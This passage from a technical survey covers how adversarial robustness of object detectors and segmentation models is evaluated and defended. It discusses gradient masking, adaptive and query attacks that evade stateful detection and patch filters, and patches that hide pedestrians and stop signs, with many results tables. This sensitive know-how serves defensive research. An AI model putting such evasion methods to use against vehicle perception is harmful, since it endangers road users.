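LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) estimates how different two images look to a person. An evaluator runs both images through an image-classification network and measures the distance between the internal features it computes for each. Identical images score 0. In the experience of Winter and colleagues, changes below 0.2 are hard to see and those above 0.3 leave visible marks, but they didn't test this with viewers.

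The table shows their average measurements on VOC images.

| Attack | Stated ε | Largest pixel change | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSFD, built on YOLOv3 | 5 | 7 | 0.20 |
| EBAD | 10 | 10 | 0.11 |
| CAA | 10 | 43.5 | 0.13 |
| CAA | 30 | 56.1 | 0.31 |
| EBAD | 30 | 30 | 0.40 |

OSFD changes pixels the least, but its LPIPS is nearly double that of EBAD at ε = 10, which is nominally stronger. CAA's per-step budget of 10 allowed total changes of more than 40 levels.

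Part of OSFD's perceptual distance may come from how it was measured. OSFD resizes images, and Winter and colleagues measured its largest pixel change at the new size but measured its LPIPS and L2 after resizing the images back. A VOC image has at most 500 × 500 pixels with three colour values each, so changes of up to 7 levels can't produce an L2 above 7 × √750,000 ≈ 6,062. OSFD's average L2 was 8,256, so resizing must have added further changes.

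The averages also hide large differences between images. OSFD's LPIPS had a standard deviation of 0.08, so the perturbation was probably visible in some images but not others.

### Same model name, different result

Under TOG's attack, one copy of YOLOv3 scored 1.88% mAP and another scored 59.47%, so a model's name isn't enough to identify what was tested. For the version of TOG that makes objects vanish, the scores were 17.22% and 66.87%. The lower figures apply to an attacker who has the exact model, and the higher ones to an attacker who knows only that the target is some YOLOv3. If a paper reports only 1.88% for YOLOv3, readers can't tell which of these risks it measured.

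Preprocessing can matter as much. For example, resizing images attacked with AFOG raised DETR's mAP from 13.23% to 66.56%. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels, so a change of +30 beside one of −30 can cancel out. The 13.23% figure is relevant if the attacker can insert an image directly before the network. An attacker who alters the image earlier needs a perturbation that survives every later processing step.

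### Gradient masking

A model can appear robust because its gradients don't help an attacker find the adversarial examples that exist, a problem called gradient masking. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16. Raising a value from 130 to 131 has no effect, since both become 128. The gradient is therefore zero, and a white-box attack that relies on it can't use it to choose which way to change the pixel. But raising the value to 137 turns it into 144, and enough such changes may still make the detector fail.

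Square Attack can find these changes because it tries large shifts and compares the outputs. A white-box attacker can do everything a query attacker can, so if a query attack does more damage, the white-box attack was too weak. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists this result as a warning sign of gradient masking. Other signs are a one-step attack that beats a many-step one, an attack with no limit on the perturbation that still fails on some images, and random sampling that succeeds where gradient-based attacks fail.

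Andriushchenko and colleagues give the example of a handwritten-digit classifier that was trained to resist L∞ attacks but tested against L2 attacks, with a budget of 2.5 and pixel values between 0 and 1. The table shows how often the classifier remained correct under each attack.

| Attack | Type | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1 random start | White-box | 69.2% |
| PGD, 100 random starts | White-box | 36.0% |
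| SignHunter | Query | 94.9% |
| SimBA | Query | 75.8% |
| Bandits | Query | 32.4% |
| Square Attack | Query | 2.4% |

A researcher who ran PGD once would conclude that the model resists most attacks, though it resists almost none. SignHunter's results would have been even more misleading, so adding just any query attack isn't enough. Methods such as NES that estimate gradients from small test changes can fail for the same reason as PGD.

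The absence of warning signs does not prove that a defence works. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) describes a defence that passed the usual checks even though its apparent robustness came mainly from gradient masking. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree and notes that black-box checks take a lot of computation and are sensitive to their settings.

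A model can look more robust than it is when an attack runs for too few steps. According to *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), the segmentation model Mask2Former looked slightly more robust than others under a 20-step attack, but was "merely harder to attack".

### SEA: keeping the worst of three attacks

Segmentation attacks can also fail because of their loss function. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to a pixel's correct class. Its gradient with respect to that class's raw score has size 1 − p. A pixel that is still classified correctly, with p = 0.45, therefore has a weight of 0.55, while one that is already misclassified, with p = 0.01, has a weight of 0.99. As a result, most of the gradient comes from pixels that are already misclassified.

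Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) avoid this in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*. Their evaluation, SEA, runs three white-box attacks with different losses:

- Masked cross-entropy ignores pixels that are already wrong, though some may become correct again while the attack ignores them.
- Balanced masked cross-entropy also divides each pixel's loss by the number of pixels in its class in the training data. This gives small classes more weight and targets mIoU.
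- The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of the difference between two probability distributions, has a gradient that fades as p approaches zero. It needs no mask.

Each attack takes 300 steps. It begins with a budget of 2ε, continues at 1.5ε and finishes at ε, because attacks that used ε throughout sometimes got stuck.

SEA then keeps the worst result for each image. Suppose one attack leaves 20% of the pixels correct in image A and 60% in image B, while another leaves 50% and 30%. Both average 40%, but an attacker who can choose between them for each image can reduce accuracy to 20% and 30%, an average of 25%. mIoU pools pixels from the whole test set, so the most damaging attack on one image can depend on the attacks chosen for the others. SEA therefore starts with the attack that gives the lowest overall mIoU and switches individual images to another attack whenever that lowers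 the score further.

The next table shows results on VOC for a model trained to resist attacks, with pixel accuracy first and mIoU second. CosPGD and SegPGD are earlier attacks designed for segmentation.

| Attack | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosPGD | 89.0 / 65.6 | 77.8 / 47.3 | 56.6 / 26.4 |
| SegPGD | 88.7 / 64.8 | 74.2 / 41.4 | 45.3 / 15.8 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 88.7 / 64.9 | 73.9 / 41.3 | 38.6 / 15.1 |
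| Masked cross-entropy | 89.2 / 65.9 | 74.0 / 40.6 | 31.5 / 10.3 |
| Balanced masked cross-entropy | 90.4 / 67.4 | 77.4 / 38.4 | 36.9 / 6.7 |
| SEA | 88.6 / 64.9 | 71.7 / 34.6 | 28.1 / 5.5 |

Without an attack, the model scores 92.7% accuracy and 75.9% mIoU. The choice of attack hardly affects the results at ε = 4/255, but at 12/255 the mIoU measured with SegPGD is almost three times as high as with SEA. SEA has an advantage because it takes three times as many steps as any single attack. However, with the same number of steps as SegPGD, masked cross-entropy alone lowers accuracy to 31.5%, compared with 45.3% for SegPGD.

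SEA has no black-box component, so it may overestimate the robustness of a defence that masks gradients, as Croce and colleagues acknowledge. Adding a label-only attack such as DLA would take little extra compute.

### How many images are enough?

If an attack succeeds on a share p of n independently chosen images, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 50 successes in 100 images, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 100) ≈ 0.098, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 60%. With 1,000 images, the margin shrinks to about 3 percentage points. Many query attacks, including PRFA and SegPAR, have been tested on only 100 images because each image can take thousands of queries.

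The margin of error is wider for the difference between two attacks' success rates. If each attack succeeds on about 50% of its own set of 100 images, the margin for the difference is about 14 percentage points. Testing both attacks on the same images usually narrows this margin, because images that are hard for one attack are often hard for the other.

mAP has no such simple formula, but evaluators can resample the test images many times, recalculate mAP and see how much it varies. Frames from one video are too alike to count as independent, so the resampling should use whole videos. Repeated runs can differ too. Kang and Baek found that clean mAP varied by up to 0.03 between runs of the same model, because some GPU operations don't give exactly the same result each time. That is larger than the gap of 0.01 to 0.02 between RT-DETR and YOLO11 on printed patches.

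### What a credible evaluation reports

Nguyen and colleagues list differences in datasets, metrics, target classes and query limits as reasons why published results can't be compared fairly. A reader needs at least the following to judge a result:

- the exact model weights, software version, image size and preprocessing, plus the confidence and NMS thresholds
- what the attacker knows, and which outputs each query returns
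- the definition of success, with clean scores and results for random noise or a plain patch of the same size
- success at several budgets and query limits, with failed attempts included
- the measured size of the change in the final image, including a perceptual distance
- results from several strong attacks, among them a query attack and one adapted to any defence
- the number of images, margins of error and variation between runs
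- misses, wrong labels and false alarms for each class and distance

The last item matters most for a vehicle. Suppose 100 pedestrians appear in a test, 20 of them within 20 metres of the car, and two attacks each hide 20 people:

| Attack | Missed within 20 m | Missed beyond 20 m | Missed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 of 20 (80%) | 4 of 80 (5%) | 20% |
| B | 0 of 20 (0%) | 20 of 80 (25%) | 20% |

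Attack A is far more dangerous at low speed, but the overall miss rate is the same. Real attacks can differ in this way. GARSDC's faint noise did proportionally less damage to large objects. Cao and colleagues report that patches trained on low-resolution images work poorly on high-resolution driving images, where pedestrians fill a smaller part of the frame. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (2024) found that defences can be uneven too, with some adversarially trained models protecting large objects more than small ones.

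An object's size in pixels is only a rough guide to its distance, since a 1.2-metre child at 20 metres looks as tall as a 1.8-metre adult at 30 metres. Evaluators therefore need measured distances, which ordinary photo collections such as COCO don't provide.

For video, the evaluation should also report the longest run of consecutive misses. At 30 frames per second, a detector that finds a pedestrian in every fifth frame misses 80% of frames, but a car at 50 km/h travels only 2.3 metres between detections. If the detector instead misses 24 frames in a row and then finds the pedestrian in the next six, the miss rate is still 80%, but the car travels nearly 12 metres without a detection.

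## How much robustness does adversarial training give?

Adversarial training is the best-studied defence for detectors and segmentation models. The model trains on attacked images with their correct labels to learn to predict those labels despite the perturbation. Researchers call the result a robust or hardened model. The measured robustness depends heavily on whether the test attack targets the hardened model or the original one.

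### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the loss small on clean images. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make it small on the worst image within the budget:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(x + δ, θ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

The inner maximum is a white-box attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. Suppose a photograph of a pedestrian has a loss of 0.3, and three perturbations within the budget raise it to 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4. Training adjusts θ to lower the 1.4. A different perturbation may then be the worst, so the attack has to run again on the new parameters:

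1. Take a small batch of images with their correct boxes and classes.
2. Attack the current model with several steps of PGD to find a perturbation for each image.
3. Adjust θ to lower the loss on the perturbed images.
4. Repeat with the next batch.

Ten PGD steps make each update take roughly ten times as much computation. "Free" adversarial training reduces this by using each gradient calculation to change both the pixels and the parameters. It repeats each batch several times and makes correspondingly fewer passes through the dataset. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, trained Faster R-CNN both ways. The free version scored 69.7 mAP on clean images and 32.2 under attack. The ten-step version scored 68.9 and 32.4, and took about ten times as much computation.

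### Box, class and objectness losses can conflict

A detector's loss is a sum of several terms, and a perturbation that increases one can decrease another. Suppose an image has two pixels, and the gradient is (2, −1) for the class loss and (−1, −2) for the box loss. An attack on the box loss lowers both pixels. Lowering each by one level adds 1 + 2 = 3 to the box loss but changes the class loss by −2 + 1 = −1, so the class prediction slightly improves. Training on the perturbed image therefore does little to prevent class errors.

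Choi and Tian (2022), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, looked for this conflict in YOLOv4, whose loss also has an objectness term. They built adversarial examples of a street image from each loss and plotted them in two dimensions using t-SNE. The class and box examples formed separate groups, while the objectness examples overlapped both. t-SNE can exaggerate such gaps, so the damage from each attack is better evidence. On KITTI driving images with ε = 4, attacking objectness lowered mAP from 80.1 to 28.4. Attacking the box loss lowered it by only about 4 points, and attacking the class loss by about 3.

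The training method builds a one-step attack from each loss, keeps the attack that raises the total loss most, and trains on the attacked image together with the clean one. The table compares this method with simpler alternatives by mAP under a ten-step objectness attack at ε = 4.

| Loss attacked in training | KITTI | COCO traffic images |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 28.4 | 22.2 |
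| Box | 37.9 | 33.2 |
| Class | 39.3 | 31.7 |
| Objectness | 49.4 | 33.3 |
| Total | 39.7 | 34.6 |
| Worst of the three | 42.3 | 34.8 |

Training against objectness attacks was clearly best on KITTI, and it also did best there when the test attack targeted the total loss. On the COCO images, the choice of training attack changed the score by only three points. Choi and Tian suspect the losses conflict less on those images. They don't report how the adversarially trained models score on clean images, so any loss of accuracy there is unknown.

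Li and colleagues also tested two adversarial training methods that use attack losses designed for detectors. Neither clearly beat training with attacks on the detector's total loss. The network's initial weights made a much larger difference.

### Starting from a robust backbone

Detector training usually starts from a backbone pretrained to classify ImageNet's more than one million images. Earlier defences used an ordinary backbone and introduced attacks only during detection training, on far fewer images. Li and colleagues started from a backbone adversarially trained on ImageNet, then continued adversarial training on the whole detector.

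The table shows mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, first on clean images and then under a 20-step white-box attack on the trained model's classification loss. DN-DETR is a transformer detector, and all the models have ResNet-50 backbones.

| Detector and test | Ordinary training | Adversarial training, ordinary backbone | Adversarial training, robust backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, VOC, ε = 8 | 80.4 / 0.1 | 58.5 / 19.0 | 69.7 / 32.2 |
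| Faster R-CNN, COCO, ε = 4 | 62.2 / 0.1 | 41.2 / 18.6 | 49.3 / 25.5 |
| FCOS, COCO, ε = 4 | 60.9 / 1.4 | 35.6 / 17.7 | 46.6 / 25.2 |
| DN-DETR, COCO, ε = 4 | 61.9 / 0.2 | 44.8 / 18.4 | 49.1 / 27.7 |

The robust backbone improved every detector's scores on both clean and attacked images. The three detector types also scored similarly, which suggests that the backbone matters more than the parts that turn its features into boxes. Replacing ResNet-50 with ConvNeXt-T, a newer backbone of similar size, raised COCO scores to about 32 on attacked images and to between 52 and 55 on clean ones.

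Detection training can erase the advantage of a robust backbone. Li and colleagues trained the backbone at a tenth of the usual learning rate. At the full rate, with the same optimizer, Faster R-CNN scored only 54.2 on clean VOC images and 21.2 under attack. A detector that started from an ordinary backbone remained far behind one that started from a robust backbone, even after ten times as many passes through VOC.

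Adversarial training on ImageNet takes three or four times as long as ordinary training, but developers can download the finished backbones. Training the detector with the free method takes about as much computation as ordinary training. Adversarial training adds no computation when the detector is in use.

The protection is weakest for small objects. On the main COCO measure, the hardened Faster R-CNN scored 22.2 AP on large objects under attack and 5.6 on small ones. A distant pedestrian, who appears small in the image, would therefore get little protection.

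Li and colleagues also re-tested an earlier defence, AARD, whose developers had reported 41.5 mAP under attack. With smaller PGD steps and the same ε, AARD scored 0.7, below the undefended detector's 1.3. It relied on recognizing attacked images, which it could do only when the perturbations were large.

### Training YOLOv3 on stored attack images

Winter and colleagues attacked the VOC training images in advance, rather than at every training step, and fine-tuned YOLOv3 on the results for 50 passes. The table gives mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The OSFD test images were made with two surrogate models, but the OSFD training images were made only with YOLOv3.

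| Fine-tuned on | Clean | EBAD, ε = 50 | OSFD (YOLOv3) | OSFD (Faster R-CNN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.8 | 18.1 | 6.6 | 22.4 |
| Clean images | 75.8 | 28.1 | 8.3 | 23.3 |
| EBAD, ε = 50 | 68.7 | 66.0 | 49.4 | 57.7 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 53.5 | 69.1 | 69.8 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0 | 64.8 | 68.9 | 69.8 |

Training on OSFD, which distorts features, gave only partial protection against strong EBAD, which changes labels. Replacing a quarter of the images with EBAD images provided most of the missing protection, with almost no loss in performance elsewhere. The same mixture raised Faster R-CNN's score under strong EBAD from 51.5 to 62.1. But the mixture may also give only partial protection against attacks it doesn't contain, as OSFD training did against EBAD.

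These scores look far better than those of Li and colleagues, but the test was probably much easier. Winter and colleagues write that they used the same attacks as in their earlier benchmark, but don't say whether they reran them on the hardened detectors. The results suggest they reused the old attacked images. After training on EBAD images, the detector scored 68.7 on clean images and 70.0 on images attacked with EBAD at ε = 10. A new attack with access to the loss should almost never improve the detector's accuracy. Fine-tuning on clean images, which isn't a defence, also raised the score under that attack from 22.0 to 48.7.

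Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, so the perturbations in old test images may stop working even if equally harmful ones exist within the same budget. An adaptive attacker would search for those using queries or a hardened surrogate. Li and colleagues did attack the finished model, and their Faster R-CNN kept only 32.2 mAP on the same VOC test set, with a budget close to OSFD's largest pixel change of 7.

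The 69.1 still shows useful robustness against an attacker who prepares images on the public YOLOv3 and can't adapt them. The hardened detector did equally well on OSFD images from Faster R-CNN, so it hadn't simply memorized one surrogate's perturbations.

### Robust segmentation

Croce and colleagues also found that robust ImageNet backbones were important for segmentation. An earlier defence, DDC-AT, reached 76.0 mIoU on clean VOC images but 0.1 under their SEA evaluation at ε = 2/255. They attribute such failures to the difficulty of attacking every pixel at once, which makes it hard to find the perturbation that maximises the loss during training. Their own training needed up to five attack steps per update and more passes through the data than ordinary training. Starting from a robust backbone cut training time by up to a factor of six.

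The next table shows mIoU under SEA, with ConvNeXt-T backbones in the first three rows and a small vision transformer in the last.

| Model | Clean | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPerNet, VOC, ordinary training | 77.2 | below 1 | below 1 |
| UPerNet, VOC, robust backbone | 75.9 | 64.9 | 34.6 |
| UPerNet, ADE20K, robust backbone | 31.7 | 17.2 | 4.9 |
| Segmenter, ADE20K, robust backbone | 28.7 | 14.9 | 5.4 |

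The ordinary model's score is given as "below 1" because it was already down to 0.6 at the smaller budget of 1/255. The hardened VOC model lost only 1.3 points on clean images and kept most of its accuracy at 4/255. Robustness was much lower on ADE20K, which has many more classes. At 4/255, the hardened UPerNet still labelled 55.5% of ADE20K pixels correctly, but its mIoU of 17.2 means that it segmented many of the less common classes poorly.

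### Do black-box attacks still work on hardened models?

*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested 13 black-box attacks on ImageNet classifiers. The table gives success rates for three of them at ε = 4/255. BASES uses queries to adjust how much weight it gives each surrogate, much as EBAD does, and TREMBA uses surrogates to narrow a query search. Swin-L is a large transformer with a more elaborate form of adversarial training.

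| Attack | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Hardened ResNet-50 | Hardened Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 79.0% | 16.1% | 8.7% |
| TREMBA | 89.6% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| BASES | 81.1% | 2.8% | 1.3% |

The surrogate-based attacks lost almost all their effect, partly because their surrogates were ordinary models. When Djilani and colleagues gave BASES hardened surrogates, its success rate rose from 1.3% to 12.6% on Swin-L but fell from 81.1% to 17.9% on the ordinary ResNet-50, so an attacker has to guess which kind of model the target is. The budget also matters. At 16/255, TREMBA succeeded on 32.7% of images against the hardened ResNet-50. Label-only attacks can also defeat hardened classifiers, as DPAttack did about half the time.

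Djilani and colleagues leave detection and segmentation to future work, and there are several reasons to expect different results there. An attack on a detector can succeed without changing a label. Detectors report small objects, for which adversarial training helps least. The parts of a detector that predict boxes learn from much smaller datasets than ImageNet. A classifier's resistance to faint noise doesn't show how a detector would respond to a printed patch.

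Li and colleagues tested black-box transfer by building perturbations on five hardened detectors and applying them to a sixth, DN-DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone. Its mAP on COCO fell from 49.1 to between 33.9 and 35.9, compared with 27.7 under a white-box attack. The transferred attacks therefore lowered mAP about two-thirds as much as the white-box attack. Attacks transferred better between detectors with the same backbone, which is a problem if developers all download the same few robust backbones.

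That test used no queries. A query attack with the same budget shouldn't push DN-DETR far below 27.7, unless the white-box attack missed much worse perturbations. Running Square Attack or PRFA on the hardened detectors would test this.

Song and colleagues ran SegPAR, their label-only query attack, on segmentation models hardened with DDC-AT and another method. Adversarial training helped substantially on Cityscapes but only slightly on VOC. They suggest that an attack on scattered pixels must search more locations in Cityscapes' larger images. If so, some of the protection comes from the difficulty of the search and could shrink with a better attack or more queries.

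### The cost in clean accuracy

A hardened model is usually less accurate on ordinary images, which make up nearly all of its inputs. On COCO, Faster R-CNN lost 12.9 points of clean mAP even with the robust backbone. Winter and colleagues' YOLOv3 lost only 2.3 points after training on OSFD images, perhaps because stored perturbations are easier to learn than new ones generated at every step. That loss is hard to distinguish from random variation, because clean mAP did not fall steadily as the share of OSFD images in the training set rose. It was 74.1 at 25%, 71.8 at 50%, 72.8 at 75% and 73.5 at 100%.

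Stronger training doesn't always buy more robustness. In free adversarial training, Li and colleagues varied how often each batch repeats:

| Repeats per batch | Clean mAP | mAP under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75.7 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 69.7 | 32.2 |
| 6 | 64.7 | 31.1 |

Increasing the number of repeats from two to four lowered clean accuracy by six points and raised accuracy under attack by 6.5. Increasing it from four to six lowered both.

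The training method can also improve the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) studies models that work out where a photograph was taken by matching it to known places. Plain adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of two such models by 9.5 and 6.9 points within three passes through the data. The paper's method lowered it by 2.2 and 1.4 points at that stage, and later reached 47.3% and 55.3% accuracy under attack while losing less than five points of clean accuracy. Plain training eventually reached higher robustness, but lost about three times as much clean accuracy.

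Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. If we treat mAP as an average over images, as a rough approximation, and q is the share of images under white-box attack, the ordinary Faster R-CNN scores 62.2(1 − q) + 0.1q on COCO and the hardened one scores 49.3(1 − q) + 25.5q. The two are equal at q ≈ 0.34, so the hardened detector has the better average only if attackers alter more than a third of the images. An operator may still prefer it if a complete failure during a rare attack would be much worse than a few more ordinary misses, though those misses can include pedestrians.

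## Can attacks be detected, filtered or provably ruled out at run time?

Adversarial training happens before a model is deployed. Other defences work while the model is running, by watching for suspicious queries, cleaning the image, cutting out patches or computing a mathematical guarantee for each prediction. On a vehicle, such a defence has to finish before its result is too old to use. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a small YOLO detector at 66.9 frames per second on a Jetson AGX Xavier, or about 15 milliseconds per pass. They cite 100 milliseconds as a representative deadline for perception, which leaves time for six passes per image, while a 33-millisecond deadline leaves time for two.

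### Watching for runs of similar queries

A typical query attack sends hundreds or thousands of slightly different versions of one image. A stateful defence records earlier queries and flags any new one that resembles them too closely. Blacklight, for example, slides a fixed-size window across each image and turns the contents of each window into a short code. Nearly identical images share many codes, so the defence can find matches without comparing whole images. *Blacklight* (2020) reports that the defence often detected attacks after a handful of queries, when those attacks would have needed several thousand to succeed.

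Recent attacks can evade this detection. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) describes a label-only attack that evaded Blacklight, and Liu and colleagues report a 0% detection rate for DPAttack.

Developers responded with defences that compare queries in other ways. The papers on three of these, GWAD, QPA and AdvQDet, reported that a strong earlier evasion attack never succeeded against them. In 2026, Ali, Azad and colleagues at Birmingham City University re-tested all three on image classifiers, letting the attacker see confidence scores (*On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*). The table gives results from a single run at ε = 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

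| Defence | What it compares | Attack | Images that fooled the classifier | Queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GWAD | Changes between successive queries | Square Attack | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| QPA | Groups of similar queries | Square Attack | 32.5% | 98.1% |
| QPA | Groups of similar queries | Adaptive attack | 34.5% | 2.6% |
| AdvQDet | Features from an image encoder | Square Attack | 4.5% | – |
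| AdvQDet | Features from an image encoder | Adaptive attack | 21.0% | 40.6% |

QPA flagged almost every query from the ordinary Square Attack, but the attack still succeeded on a third of the images, so a high detection rate doesn't guarantee protection. Repeating the adaptive attack at the same ε raised its success rate to 54.5% against QPA and 39% against AdvQDet.

Square Attack's few successes against AdvQDet all came on the first query, when the defence had no earlier query to compare it with. AdvQDet typically needs three queries to detect an attack, and QPA needs about 18 to detect Square Attack. Many of DPAttack's successes took six queries or fewer.

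False alarms are another problem, especially on the road, where many signs look alike. At a similarity threshold of 0.90, AdvQDet wrongly matched 16% of stop signs, 91% of 30 km/h signs and every 20 km/h sign to a sign of another class. Raising the threshold to 0.95 cut the error rate to 0.5% for stop signs, but the rate for 80 km/h signs was still 73%. AdvQDet answers a flagged query with the stored prediction for the most similar earlier image, so a false alarm could return the wrong speed limit. *Enhancing Stateful Detection* warns that Blacklight may flag harmless stills from a surveillance camera. Successive frames from a car's camera would probably cause the same problem.

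Stateful defences are therefore better suited to an online service, where each user has an account and sends separate images. Even there, they can't detect an attack being prepared elsewhere. A printed patch and an OSFD perturbation built on a surrogate both reach the target only once they are finished. An attacker who owns a copy of the product can also query it in private.

### Hiding, rounding and randomizing

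An operator can make each answer less informative by rounding the detector's scores or removing them. If scores are rounded to one decimal place, 0.91 and 0.88 both appear as 0.9, so a random search gets no sign of progress from the score until the true score falls below 0.85, though the box coordinates may still show some. Removing the scores didn't stop DPAttack, and rounding them removes less information.

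Adding random noise to the scores makes the attacker repeat measurements. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, and the attacker wants to detect a true drop of 0.01. If the attacker averages n scores for each of two images, the typical error in the difference is 0.05 × √(2/n). Reducing that error to 0.005 takes n = 200, so a comparison that needed two queries now needs 400. The noise therefore makes an attack slower but doesn't rule it out, and it gives honest users less accurate scores.

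The operator can also randomize the input. Ali and colleagues added random cropping and resizing to AdvQDet, which lowered the adaptive attack's success rate from 21% to 11% in a single run. A version of the attack with many more queries raised it to 17%. With larger perturbations allowed (ε = 0.09) and 21 restarts, cropping lowered the success rate from 75.5% to 49%. These tests used classifiers, which need to recognize only one main object, whereas a detector would miss any pedestrian outside the crop.

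### Cleaning the image and cutting out patches

Purification is meant to remove a perturbation before the image reaches the model. JPEG compression discards fine detail, which may include faint noise. Resizing can have a similar effect, as it did with AFOG. But an attacker who expects one of these steps can include it when optimizing the perturbation, much as expectation over transformation includes changes of viewpoint.

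Local gradient smoothing (LGS) suppresses regions where pixel values change abruptly, as they do in many adversarial patches. Other methods try to find and remove the patch. Segment and Complete (SAC) uses a segmentation network to mark suspicious pixels, extends the marked area to cover a whole patch, then masks it. Jedi searches for regions of high entropy, where pixel values are unusually hard to predict. PAD looks for regions that have little in common with their surroundings and respond differently to recompression, so it doesn't need to be trained on example patches.

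Wu and colleagues tested several of these defences, but not PAD, on the same patches. They inserted the patches digitally and counted an attack as successful if the detector missed the object, gave it the wrong class or placed the box badly. The first six rows show attack success rates in percent.

| Test | No defence | JPEG | LGS | SAC | Jedi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, ordinary patch | 72.8 | 75.1 | 52.1 | 72.8 | 65.5 |
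| Stop sign, smooth patch | 37.5 | 36.0 | 41.4 | 37.5 | 48.3 |
| Person, square patch | 58.7 | 56.7 | 29.8 | 12.4 | 33.2 |
| Person, rectangular patch | 68.5 | 67.4 | 56.3 | 63.5 | 58.7 |
| Traffic light, wide patch | 72.9 | 76.5 | 35.1 | 13.1 | 54.7 |
| Car, patch in a fixed place | 91.3 | 89.5 | 64.8 | 64.4 | 88.2 |
| Clean mAP at IoU 0.5 | 56.2 | 53.7 | 47.2 | 55.8 | – |
| Running time | 1× | 6.7× | 1.1× | 5.6× | – |

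SAC was the best of these against square, noisy patches, the kind it was designed for. On stop signs its results were the same as with no defence, which suggests that it never detected the patches. LGS and Jedi increased the success rate of the smooth patch. JPEG compression hardly helped, perhaps because it preserves the coarse structure of a large, visible patch. The patches were optimized against the undefended detector, so an attacker who adapted them to a particular filter would probably do better.

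If each pass takes 15 milliseconds, LGS would take about 16 milliseconds per image, SAC 84 and JPEG 100. Only LGS fits a 33-millisecond deadline, but it lowers clean mAP by nine points. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) describes the same speed problem in shops without staff, where patch removal can limit the number of frames the system processes. It adds that these methods struggle with several patches at once.

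### Changing the detector for every frame

Wu and colleagues' own defence, AdROD, randomizes the detector. A small generator network turns random numbers into slight changes to the detector's parameters and a matching shuffle of the pixels in every 4 × 4 block. AdROD creates ten such detectors for each frame. A patch that hides a stop sign from some of them may fail on others, so strong disagreement at one position suggests an attack. Because AdROD learns only from clean images, it depends less on the type of patch than adversarial training on patched stop signs, which gave cars much weaker protection.

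The shuffle works only because the generated detectors have learned to handle it. When Wu and colleagues applied it to the ordinary detector, clean mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 fell from 56.2 to 13.2 and the attack's success rate rose from 72.8% to 83.4%.

The continuous version, AdROD-I, limited attack success to between 9% and 29% in the digital patch tests, with a clean mAP of 54.1. In the researchers' outdoor test, a printed patch on a real stop sign succeeded in 2.5% of frames on average. In a third-party vehicle test at 20 km/h, two patches succeeded in 31% and 22% of frames, compared with 76% and 72% without the defence. The percentages from the vehicle test are consistent with totals of only 29 and 32 frames, so they are rough estimates.

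Wu and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks. The best one raised the success rate on stop signs from 19.5% to 25.7%, but these attacks may have been too weak to show the defense's limits. When the attacker optimized a patch against ten simulated detectors, it hid the sign from even the undefended detector in only about 23% of cases. A better optimizer might find patches that defeat both the undefended and defended detectors.

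AdROD-I runs at 5.4 frames per second on the Jetson. A second version, AdROD-II, normally runs only the ordinary detector and adds the others when it detects a possible attack.

### Checking detections against the scene

A context check compares each detection with the rest of the scene and flags combinations that rarely occur, such as a boat on a motorway. Attackers can design attacks to evade this check, as in CAA's zero-query successor. Context checks are also poor at detecting a missing pedestrian, because the street looks ordinary without that pedestrian. Other checks examine the object itself, as in Zimmer and colleagues' proposal to count the shapes on traffic signs, or compare camera data with data from other sensors.

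AdROD-II uses video to detect missing objects. A real object usually shrinks, passes behind something or moves out of view before it disappears. A tracker predicts where each object should be in the next frame. If an object vanishes abruptly and doesn't return within three frames, AdROD-II runs the randomized detectors one after another until one finds the object or ten have run.

In the outdoor test, the attack succeeded in 5.8% of frames on average. Activating the defence after a missed detection in only one frame lowered this to 3.3%, but then almost every momentary miss by the detector triggered it. The Jetson ran AdROD-II at 68.7 frames per second in normal use, about the same as the undefended detector, and at 13.9 under attack, which still meets the 100-millisecond deadline.

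The method works only if the detector has found the object at least once. In simulated drives towards a patched stop sign, the car never missed the stop at speeds up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h, it occasionally missed the stop because the sign appeared in fewer frames and the tracker had less time to lock on. With AdROD-I, the car missed no stops at that speed.

### Median smoothing: a guarantee for box coordinates

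All these results concern particular attacks, and a new attack may do better. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change the output beyond a stated limit.

*Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first certified defence for object detectors. Its method, median smoothing, makes many copies of the image and adds different Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each. It runs the detector on every copy and outputs the median of each box coordinate. The guarantee covers any perturbation with an L2 norm of at most ε.

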